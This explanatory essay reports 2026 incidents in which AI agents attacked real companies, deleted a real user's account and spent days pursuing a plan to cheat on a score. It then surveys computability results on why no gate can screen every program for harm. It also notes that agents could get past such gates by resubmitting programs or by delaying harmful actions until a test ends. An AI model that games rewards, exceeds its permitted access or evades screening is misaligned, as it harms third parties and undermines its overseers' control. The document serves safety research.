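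Anthropic's first account of the break-ins was misleading. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

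OpenAI published its own findings about the Hugging Face attack on the same day as METR. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that the company had still not disclosed some things. METR's account is also limited, because OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information, and the investigators had only six days at the company. They relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of that model. METR says it could not rule out deception by its AI assistants.

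### Whether the failures were scattered or purposeful

A failure may be more dangerous if the model is steadily pursuing a goal than if it is behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Dividing variance by total error gives what the researchers call *error-incoherence*, which runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

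For example, suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 10 has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers −10 half the time and 10 the other half has the same error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1. A model that answers −2 half the time and 14 the other half also has an error of 100. Its average answer is 6, so bias contributes 36 and variance 64, and its incoherence is 0.64.

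Hägele and colleagues used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and code. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more scattered as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more scattered, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

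Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions they tended to be more scattered, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate an optimiser step by step. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

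Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Some of what happened in 2026 fits this. Anthropic found no hidden goals behind the incidents with Mythos Preview. In another case, its internal research model recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so the good outcome may have been largely chance.

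Other incidents were much less random. In all four runs that made up the Opus 4.7 break-in, the model mistook the same real company for its target. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days on the same plan to cheat. Their only goal was a good score, but they pursued it persistently and at other people's expense.

The difference may be due to the tasks. Hägele and colleagues chose questions with clear right answers, where they thought the models' training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. They worry that bias would dominate if the training objective were wrong. Anthropic suspects that such a flaw contributed to its models' behaviour. When it deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in settings that rewarded cheating, that version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models Anthropic tested did.

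Scattered errors are easier to reduce when a task can be repeated. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each science question from one model and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averaging 32 answers left about a thirty-second of it. They point out that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because its actions often can't be undone. For example, more runs would not have restored the real user's account that Opus 4.7 deleted.

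## Proofs that no program can screen all others for harm

Anthropic and OpenAI discovered what their agents would do only after the agents had done it. A *gate* is an automatic check that examines a program before it runs and decides whether to allow it. A gate is *sound* if it never accepts a harmful program, and *complete* if it never rejects a harmless one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. But no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete for all programs. The proof uses a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

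### The halting problem

A program *halts* if it eventually stops running. A program that counts to ten halts, but one that keeps adding one to a number, with unlimited memory, runs forever. The *halting problem* is to work out, from any program's code and input, whether it will halt. Running the program may not give the answer, because a program that has run for a year could still stop a minute later.

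No program can solve this problem in every case. To see why, suppose that someone has written a program called Predict, which always finishes and is always right. It takes the code of any program, along with an input, and answers "halts" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use Predict to write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of a program and follows these steps:

1. Use Predict to find out whether that program would halt if its input were its own code.
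2. If the answer is "halts", run forever.
3. If the answer is "runs forever", halt.

(A program can take its own code as input because code is just text. A program that counts words can count the words in its own code.)

When Contrary is given its own code as input, it runs forever if Predict returns "halts" and halts if Predict returns "runs forever". Predict is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

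A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no single procedure that always finishes can answer it correctly in every case. Whether a program halts is undecidable, even though every program either halts or doesn't and people can often tell which. A procedure could be right about billions of programs, but it would be wrong or give no answer about some others.

It is also easier to confirm that a program halts than that it doesn't. If it halts, anyone can confirm this by running it for long enough. There can't be equally checkable evidence for every program that runs forever. If there were, a computer could run a program and search for such evidence at the same time. Eventually either the program would halt or the search would find the evidence, which would solve the halting problem.

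### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same difficulty affects almost every question about what programs do. Any property is undecidable if it depends only on the output a program gives for each input, and if some programs have the property and others don't. For example, no procedure can always tell whether a password checker accepts exactly one password.

Suppose there were such a procedure. To find out whether some program M halts, a programmer could write a password checker that first runs M, ignores the result, and then accepts only the word "swordfish". The checker accepts one password if M halts and none if M runs forever, because it then never reaches the password check. The procedure would therefore reveal whether M halts, and no procedure can do that for every M. This kind of argument is called a *reduction*, and a similar one works for any other property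 the theorem covers.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting them. A gate can likewise reject every program that contains a delete command, but it would then reject many programs that would never use the command to do harm.

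### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to AI that far surpasses human intelligence. A journal published a revised version, also called *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). The proof, which is the same in both, uses three short programs:

- Harm takes a program and its input. It returns TRUE if running the program would harm people, and FALSE otherwise.
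- Control blocks the program if Harm returns TRUE, and otherwise lets it run. It is a sound and complete gate.
- HaltHarm takes any program T and any input I. Its first line runs T on I. Its second line runs HarmHumans, an action that harms people and takes a finite time.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Assume that Harm always finishes and is always right.
2. T is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world, so the first line of HaltHarm harms nobody.
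3. The computer reaches the second line only if the first line finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts.
4. Use Harm to check HaltHarm, with T and I as the input. It must return TRUE if T halts and FALSE if T runs forever.
5. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

Control can't exist either, because anyone could learn whether T halts by seeing whether Control blocked HaltHarm.

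These steps don't depend on intelligence, and the proof would still work if HarmHumans only deleted one person's photos. To reach a conclusion about AI, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent system must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can guarantee that such a system is contained.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Developers could also build a capable AI system that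 does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. CSER accepted that a complex system could still be very hard to predict in practice.

The 2021 version is a little more cautious than the 2016 original. It calls "total containment" impossible, rather than just "containment", and notes that people can predict whether some programs will halt. It also says that anyone judging whether a machine is harmful will, at best, have a small but positive error rate. The proof supports this only if errors include rejecting harmless programs, because a gate that rejects every program it cannot show to be harmless may never accept a harmful one.

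### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines this difference between accepting and rejecting. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper has one rulebook for accepting them to run and another for rejecting them. Every decision needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check. The table shows whether the rulebooks can cover every program without making a mistake, for each of three rules. In these rules, opening a safe stands for any forbidden action.

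| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, the certificate can be the number of steps it takes. Anyone can check this by running the program for that many steps. But certificates can't cover every program that keeps the safe shut. Some of those programs run a calculation and would open the safe if it halted, so certifying all of them would mean certifying that each calculation that runs forever never halts, which is impossible.

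A gatekeeper could check for leaks by running a program twice with different secrets and comparing the reports, but reports that match so far may differ later. If one report is a line longer, the program may have finished the shorter one, which would be a leak, or it may just be writing it more slowly. Similarly, a program may still answer a request it has left waiting, and may never answer the next one even after answering a thousand.

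Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can cover every program that complies with a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events is always enough to establish compliance. A rule that a program must publish a signed statement before acting meets this condition. People who write rules for AI agents can therefore make compliance easier to certify by requiring a visible action, though many important rules are about things an agent must never do.

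Any sound rulebook also fails to approve some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a program. It searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook had such a certificate, the program would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore has no such certificate, the search never ends and the safe stays shut. Somebody who knows that the rulebook is sound can see that this program is safe and add it to the list, but the enlarged rulebook will miss another program written in the same way. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the missed program was only about 940 characters longer than the checker.

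### A program that depends on Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, such as 10 = 3 + 7. No one had proved or disproved it when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, although researchers had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ (four billion billion).

A program could check each even number from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Its code is short, and a reviewer could understand every line and still not know whether it is harmless.

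Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, and it never opened the safe. For comparison, he tested a program that would open the safe if it found a square number of at least one million. That program opened the safe at step 1,001, so a shorter test would have missed this.

The Goldbach program by itself is decidable, since any one program has only one correct answer. If someone proves the conjecture, a gate that accepts mathematical proofs can approve the program. But a programmer could then replace Goldbach's conjecture with another open problem of the same kind.

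### Better AI checkers

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, considered whether a sufficiently good AI model could get round these limits. They studied systems in which a model suggests answers and a reliable program checks each one. The answers were ways of breaking in when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and proofs in the more than 700 mathematical manuscripts the company published in October 2026.

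One working attack establishes that a program is unsafe, just as one valid proof establishes a theorem, but failing to find an attack doesn't establish that a program is safe. Kang and Kim prove that if a model has to give up after a limited number of attempts, there will always be infinitely many unsafe programs for which it finds no attack, however good it is. A better model will find more attacks, but only a proof can make it certain that a program has no weaknesses of a given kind. The theorems don't rule out such proofs for particular programs, and a good enough model might find many of them.

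Randomness doesn't help either. Pérez-Acle shows that if a checker that tosses coins had at least a two-thirds chance of being right about each program, programmers could use it to build one that was always right without tossing coins. An undecidable rule can't have a checker that is always right, so it can't have such a coin-tossing checker either.

### Time limits and finite computers

The halting problem doesn't arise if a program may run only for a fixed number of steps. A gatekeeper can run it in a sandbox for that many steps and see whether it opens the safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no check that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case.

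Suppose the limit is a million steps and a checker always finishes within a thousand. A programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, opens the safe if the checker classifies it as harmless, and otherwise does nothing. The checker would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave. To avoid this, the checker must take so long that the program has no time left to act on the answer.

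Pérez-Acle tried this against eight checkers, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker ran each program for the full time limit and was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran programs for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden command, were wrong every time. A faster checker can still avoid approving any harmful program, but it must sometimes reject a safe one or give no verdict.

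Real computers have limited memory, and a program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it gets no new input, it will loop forever once it repeats a state. So a gatekeeper could in principle run it for 2ᵐ steps and know everything it will ever do.

Checking a program by running through its states is infeasible for all but tiny programs. A program with 100 bits of memory, enough for about 13 characters of text, can have more than 10³⁰ states. Running through them at a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years. Many programs settle into a loop far sooner, but a checker that is always right must allow for those that don't. It also needs at least about as much memory as the largest programs it judges.

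### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper must refuse every forbidden program and may have to accept certain others, such as the ones a business needs, but it doesn't have to classify the rest. Pérez-Acle proves that it can meet these requirements if and only if there is a checkable set that includes every program it must accept and none that it must refuse. The set has to be decidable if the gatekeeper must always reach a verdict. If it can leave some programs waiting forever, certificates for the programs in the set are enough.

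For example, a gatekeeper could accept only programs with two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. It can recognise these programs from their text, and none of them breaks any of the three rules. This gatekeeper is sound but far from complete, and it is useful only to someone who doesn't need more complicated programs.

Pérez-Acle tested a simple gate on every possible machine of a few very small sizes to measure how many safe machines it would reject. The gate approved only machines that contained no forbidden command. It approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A better gate could approve every safe machine of these sizes, because machines this small are easy to check completely.

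Proof-carrying code requires the programmer to supply a proof that each program is safe, so the gate only has to check the proof. The Ethereum blockchain instead charges each transaction for its computation and stops it when its budget runs out. Neither method distinguishes harmful programs from harmless ones in general.

### 2.2 million random programs

A theorem about all programs doesn't establish how often ordinary ones cause trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, and found that about 1.6% of them opened the safe. He then checked how many of these a short test run would have missed.

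Longer unsafe programs were harder to detect. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. For the 24-instruction programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and a 128-step test missed none. The typical unsafe program opened the safe within six steps.

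However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret, depending on program length. A 4,096-step test wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each published the same endless report for both secrets, but at a different speed for each secret, so the two reports were never the same length when the test ended.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle to screening is adversarial programs rather than typical ones. Random programs that do something forbidden usually do it early, but someone who knows how long the test runs can write a program that waits until the test is over.

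This is reassuring about accidents only for programs made of random instructions, which are very different from the code that people and AI models write. Written code can fail after a long delay that nobody planned. CrowdStrike's software ran for months before an update triggered the fault in it.

The results are less reassuring when AI agents have a reason to get past a gate. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to defeat a check on their work that did not exist. An agent doesn't need to know any computability theory to get past a gate. If it keeps submitting programs until the gate accepts one, that program may be one of the rare ones the gate gets wrong.

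### Systems guaranteed to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems only from parts with known properties, combined in ways that preserve them, instead of allowing arbitrary programs. In particular, every system would be certain to halt.

An ordinary neural network meets this condition because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output with a *judge*, a program that decides whether the output is acceptable. The question is therefore decidable, but testing every input is rarely practical. A 300-bit input, about 38 characters, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

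Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use. Whenever the judge rejects an output, a filter replaces it with one that the judge is known to accept, so the system can never give an output that the judge would reject. The hard part is writing a judge that recognises everything people would object to.

Because an agent calls a model repeatedly, it may run forever even if each call finishes. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps. They also suggest a time penalty that eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the stronger safeguard, because the penalty works only if the agent actually pursues the objective its designers wrote.

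Knowing that a program always halts is less useful than the title implies, however. For any program M, one can write another that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. The new program always halts, but it outputs 1 for some n exactly when M eventually halts, so no procedure can always tell whether a program like this will ever output 1. Pérez-Acle uses this example to show that halting is not enough when there are infinitely many possible inputs. The exhaustive test that Melo and colleagues describe works because they also limit the size of the input.

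Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system does not show what it might become if it can modify itself. This is a serious problem for a certificate issued once, but less serious for the filter and the counter, which would keep working as long as the system could not change them.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that halts may still be misaligned. It could also do a lot of harm before halting. Ariane 5 broke up 39 seconds after ignition, so a one-minute time limit on its software would not have prevented the breakup.

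### Whether smarter systems are unpredictable

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a much shorter proof of a broader claim, that nobody can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligent system. A person who could do so could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system. But a superintelligent system is by definition more intelligent than any person.

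The proof assumes that predicting a decision requires the intelligence to make it, but someone with a copy of the system could run the copy on the same input and read off the decision without understanding it. This works only if the copy behaves identically and the person knows the input in advance.

Even if the proof were sound, safety wouldn't require people to predict every decision an AI makes. The developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could not predict each of its moves. As Yampolskiy points out, they could predict that it would try to win. They could also predict that it would only ever choose chess moves. This was enough to rule out almost every kind of harm. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict outcomes and make better-than-random forecasts, but still concludes that AI can never be 100% safe.

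In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. Part of the argument is a paradox in which an AI system given the order "Disobey!" violates it whether it obeys or not. This proves that no system can follow every possible order, but a contradictory order needn't be dangerous, because the system can report the contradiction and wait for a new order.

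Much of the rest of the case consists of quotations from other researchers and impossibility results from other fields. Yampolskiy admits that he was, in a way, forced to cherry-pick the quotations. He also accepts that people can fully verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program. His stronger point is that nobody has proved that people can control a superintelligent system. The weaknesses in his proofs are no reason to assume that people can control one.

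### The amount of harm

All these proofs treat harm as a yes-or-no question. Pérez-Acle says that his forbidden action is a specified event and not a model of harm. Opening the safe counts as one violation whether the safe holds $10 or $10 million.

The same reasoning applies to severity. Suppose a procedure could calculate the exact damage that any program would do. A programmer could write a program that runs a computation T and, if T halts, destroys $1 million of property. The procedure would have to output $1 million if T halts and $0 if it doesn't, so it would solve the halting problem, which no general procedure can do. Therefore, no general procedure can calculate severity from code, even when everyone agrees on the value of everything the program could damage.

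Restricting what a program can affect can still limit the damage, whether or not the program halts. The length of the code does not limit it, because even a very short program can do an enormous amount before it stops.

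## How much a short program can do: the busy beaver problem

In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game about how long a small program can run before it stops. The programs are *Turing machines*, which are simple imaginary computers. Each machine has an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and reads one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. A table gives, for each state and symbol, what to write in the cell, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine stops when it reaches an entry marked "halt".

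The tape starts full of zeros. The *busy beaver function*, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting. Machines that run forever don't count.

| States | Longest run of a halting machine |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | Unknown, but far too large to write out |

The complete program of the five-state champion is shown below.

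| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Write 1, go right, enter B | Write 1, go left, enter C |
| B | Write 1, go right, enter C | Write 1, go right, enter B |
| C | Write 1, go right, enter D | Write 0, go left, enter E |
| D | Write 1, go left, enter A | Write 1, go left, enter D |
| E | Halt | Write 0, go left, enter A |

There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables, so 44 bits can specify any one of them. That is less than six characters of ordinary text. A four-state table takes 33 bits, so 11 more bits increase the longest run by a factor of about 440,000.

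### Sixty years of records

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state champion in 1989 but could not prove that no other five-state machine beat it. In 1990, Allen Brady, who had worked out S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). bbchallenge, an online group whose members mostly had no academic post, proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

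The group first left out tables that differed from another table only in the names of the states or in entries that the machine never uses. This reduced the 16.7 trillion tables to 181,385,789. Programs then worked out whether each machine halts, except for 13 machines that needed individual proofs. One of the 13 runs for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. A contributor known as mxdys wrote the whole proof in Coq, software that checks mathematical proofs.

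The six-state record is hard even to describe. Mathematicians write 10↑↑3 for 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, a tower of three tens. The record in 2022 was a tower of more than 15 tens, and Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that anyone carving its digits into atoms would run out of atoms in the universe. In June 2025, mxdys raised the record to a tower of about 11 million tens, and nine days later to

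S(6) > 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8.10)).

The innermost part is a tower of just over eight tens. Its value is the number of tens in the next tower, whose value is the number of tens in the last. This was still the record in November 2026, according to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*. A six-state table takes 56 bits, the same as seven characters of text.

The exact value of S(6) may never be known. At the end of October 2026, 608 six-state machines were still undecided, counting equivalent ones once. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down. It halts if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A statistical estimate puts the chance of this below 1 in 10^200,000,000, but nobody has proved that it can't happen. Blanchard and colleagues, aware of Brady's mistake, predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

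No program can calculate S(n) for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem, since any n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will run forever. Proving individual values also gets harder as the machines get larger. Programmers have built a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so proving the value of S(25) would require settling the conjecture. A standard set of axioms for mathematics, if consistent, is too weak to prove the value of S(748).

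### How rare the long runs are

The group determined whether every five-state machine halts, so its results cover how long all programs of this size run. Of the 181 million machines, 48,379,894 halt.

| Steps before halting | Machines | Share of those that halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to about 130 | 48,367,435 | 99.97% |
| About 130 to 4,100 | 12,276 | 0.025% |
| More than 4,100 | 183 | 0.0004% |

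Someone who picked 100,000 of the halting machines at random would have about a 68% chance of missing all 183 of the longest-running ones. They might then conclude that every five-state machine that halts does so within 4,100 steps, but the longest-running one takes more than 11,000 times as long.

The longest runs also vary widely in length. bbchallenge's *BB(5)* lists the top 20, leaving out near-duplicates. The champion runs for twice as long as the runner-up, which takes 23,554,764 steps. The next 17 machines all take about 11.8 million, and the twentieth takes only 2,358,064. Finding the twentieth-longest run would therefore give little idea of the longest, which is 20 times as long.

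The top 19 machines add 5.6 steps to the average run of all 48 million halting machines. The 12,276 machines in the middle row of the table add at most about one step combined.

Long runs would be even rarer among machines whose tables were filled in at random. A machine that halts early has usually used only a few of the entries in its table, and each way of filling in the others gives another machine that halts just as early.

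### No limit from length

A long run is harmless if the program only writes on a tape. To apply the same reasoning to severity, we can define a halting program's severity as the number of times it performs some harmful act, such as making a fraudulent payment.

There are only finitely many programs of up to a given length, so one of those that halt must have the highest severity. A reviewer might hope for a formula, f(n), that gives a safe upper limit for halting programs of up to n characters. The limit could be very generous, as long as a computer can calculate it. But no such formula exists:

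1. Assume that f is a formula of this kind.
2. Write a program that stores a number n, calculates f(n), performs the harmful act f(n) + 1 times and then halts.
3. Everything in this program except the digits of n has a fixed length. If that length is 500 characters and n is 1,000, the program has 504 characters.
4. According to the formula, no halting program of up to 1,000 characters performs the act more than f(1,000) times. This program has only 504 characters and performs it f(1,000) + 1 times, so the formula is wrong.

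If the fixed part were longer, a larger n would work, because the number of digits in n grows much more slowly than n does.

The previous section proved that no procedure can calculate the exact severity of every program from its code. The proof in this section shows that no procedure can calculate even a rough upper limit on severity from a program's length. It assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory, and that there is always something left to harm.

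### An infinite average

The expected loss from a program chosen at random can be infinite, even though it weights each program's harm by its probability. Very harmful short programs can therefore matter even if they are rare.

One way to choose a program at random is to toss a coin for each bit. *Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* (2019) describes how Ray Solomonoff used this idea in the 1960s to assign probabilities to data. The method needs a *self-delimiting* language, in which a program's own bits determine where it ends, so no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. The chance of getting a particular program of L bits is then 2⁻ᴸ.

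Consider a family of programs that each contain a whole number k, perform the harmful act k³ times and halt. A programmer can store k by following each of its binary digits with an extra bit, which is 0 if there are more digits to come and 1 if there are not. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so it becomes 10 00 11. This takes at most 2 log₂ k + 2 bits. If the rest of the program takes c bits, which are the same for every k, then

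length ≤ 2 log₂ k + 2 + c

probability ≥ 2⁻⁽ᶜ⁺²⁾ / k² = a / k²

where a is a constant. Multiplying this by the severity, k³, gives a contribution to the expected loss of at least a × k.

| k | Severity | Probability at least | Contribution at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | a | a |
| 10 | 1,000 | a / 100 | 10a |
| 100 | 1 million | a / 10,000 | 100a |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | a / 1 million | 1,000a |

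The contributions grow with k, so their sum is infinite. Other programs can only add to it, because severity is never negative.

Yet most programs in this family do little harm. A program drawn from it has a 50% chance of performing the act exactly once, and only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of performing it a billion times or more. Sampling would never give a stable estimate of the average severity. Ten times as many draws would typically give an estimate about 100 times as high, because the larger sample would probably include a much worse program.

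### De Blanc's theorem

The average can also be infinite when the programs' probabilities don't come from coin tosses. If long programs were much less likely than 2⁻ᴸ, the family above would have a finite average, but another family, in which severity grows faster than k³, could still have an infinite one. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves a theorem that covers a very wide range of probabilities.

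The theorem is about an agent that gives inputs to an unknown environment and gets outputs back. Inputs and outputs are whole numbers, and a *utility function* measures how good each output is, with harm counting as negative utility. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and is considering a new one. There are two main conditions:

- The agent gives some probability to every computable function that fits the results so far. These probabilities can shrink very quickly down the list of possible functions, but they must stay above some positive amount that a computer can calculate.
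- Utility has no limit in size, and grows at least as fast as some computable function that also has no limit.

The expected utility of the new input is then undefined. To prove this, de Blanc considers the largest output that any of the first x programs on the list gives for that input. Like the busy beaver function, this maximum grows too fast for any computable function to stay above it. The probabilities can't shrink fast enough to compensate, so infinitely many terms in the expected utility have an absolute value of at least 1, and the sum doesn't converge. It is undefined rather than infinite because some terms may be positive and others negative.

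A gatekeeper who has tested an unvetted program on a million inputs is in a similar position when considering one more. The theorem applies after any number of tests, because some computable functions match all the results so far and do something extreme on the next input.

A follow-up paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the argument to agents that interact with their environment repeatedly. If utility is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent can't use it to choose between policies. This version requires several extra assumptions, and de Blanc suggests that one of them may not be plausible.

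Both results are about an agent's beliefs, which may have little to do with how often extreme outcomes happen. An agent that gave zero probability to most of the extreme functions could have a well-defined expected utility, but it would be certain that those functions were wrong before testing them. The 2007 paper also shows that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

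### When harm has a ceiling

Real harm is bounded because there are only so many people, bank accounts and computers. No program can make infinitely many fraudulent payments. This is a good objection to the infinite average, but the average then depends on where the limit is.

Suppose the environment limits harm to M, however many times a program tries to perform the act. The programs in the family then do k³ units of harm until k reaches the cube root of M, and M units after that. Taking the probabilities as exactly a/k²:

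average from programs below the limit ≈ a × (1 + 2 + … + M^(1/3)) ≈ 0.5 × a × M^(2/3)

average from programs at the limit ≈ a × M × (1/M^(1/3)) = a × M^(2/3)

total ≈ 1.5 × a × M^(2/3)

The average is about 150a when M is 1,000, and 15,000a when M is a million. A thousandfold increase in reach makes the average harm 100 times as high, even though the programs are the same and fail just as often.

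Reach can matter more in other families. If programs perform the act k¹⁰ times instead of k³, the average grows as M to the power of 0.9, so the same thousandfold increase in reach makes it about 500 times as high. The faster severity grows with k, the closer the average is to growing in proportion to reach.

An owner who can't predict what a program will do may still be able to choose M. If a payment system accepts at most 50 payments a day from a program, none above $100, and the program can't change these limits, it can't misdirect more than $5,000 a day through that system. The owner can work this out without reading the code.

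### Random programs and real ones

Random programs are a poor model of programs that people write or train. One reason is the constant a, which is less than 1 in 10²⁴¹ if the fixed part of the program takes 100 characters, or 800 bits. Even if M were 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, the family would add less than 10⁻¹⁸⁷ harmful acts to the average. The calculation shows how the average grows with reach, but it gives no reason to expect a large average.

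Programs written by people differ from those produced by coin tosses because programmers often want to repeat an action many times, and programming languages make this easy. A command to email every customer may be no longer than a command to email one. A mistake in a written program is therefore much more likely to be repeated a million times than coin tosses would suggest. But programmers usually know roughly how many times a loop should run, and they test their code. So neither the infinite average nor the two-thirds power can be used to forecast how real software behaves.

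Programs selected for doing a job are a slightly better comparison. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026), Wolfram ran every Turing machine of a few small sizes and looked for ones that add 1 to a number. Many machines got the first few answers right and then failed. One three-state machine is correct for every input from 0 to 14 but turns 15 into 20. A four-state machine is correct up to 62 but turns 63 into 72.

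Testing inputs in numerical order is a bad way to find such errors. The three-state machine fails on one input in 16, so 50 random inputs would have about a 96% chance of exposing the error, while counting up from 0 would produce 15 correct answers in a row. But random testing can still miss rarer bugs. Wolfram argues that a bug can be "as rare as one can imagine", and compares the search for the best-hidden bug to the search for the longest-running machine.

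The errors also differ greatly in severity. Turning 63 into 72 is a small mistake. Another of Wolfram's machines seems to work normally until it gets the number 42. It then uses more and more tape and never stops. On a real computer without a memory limit for each program, a failure like this could interfere with everything else running.

Wolfram attributes such surprises to *computational irreducibility*, which means that there is often no quicker way to find out what a program will do than to run it. He also suggests that there would be little point in running a program if people could foresee everything it would do. This is less of an obstacle to safety than it sounds, because a program can still be worth running after someone proves that it behaves correctly. For example, people still have to run a sorting program to sort their lists, even if it has been proven to sort correctly. Wolfram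 proves that some of his machines always add 1 correctly, though he expects such proofs to become unmanageably long for more complicated programs.

Wolfram is more pessimistic about neural networks, which he compares to trained wild animals. Training can make a network do what its developers want in nearly every case they try, but people can rarely understand the resulting mechanism, so he thinks there is always a chance that it will do something unexpected. Wolfram did no experiments on neural networks here, and machines with three or four states can't show how often a trained model will fail or how much harm it will do.

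One of Wolfram's examples shows how to limit the effects of a process without predicting its details. It is a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells that all update at each step according to a fixed rule. The pattern inside looks random, and its details are hard to predict without running the automaton. But Wolfram shows from the rule that the pattern's white edge can only stay where it is or move inwards, so the pattern can never spread, whatever happens inside it.

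## Self-modifying agents and the tests that approve their changes

Wolfram's small machines stayed the same while he tested them and afterwards. A self-improving system changes after it passes a test, and the changed version may write the next change. Most such systems repeat the same loop:

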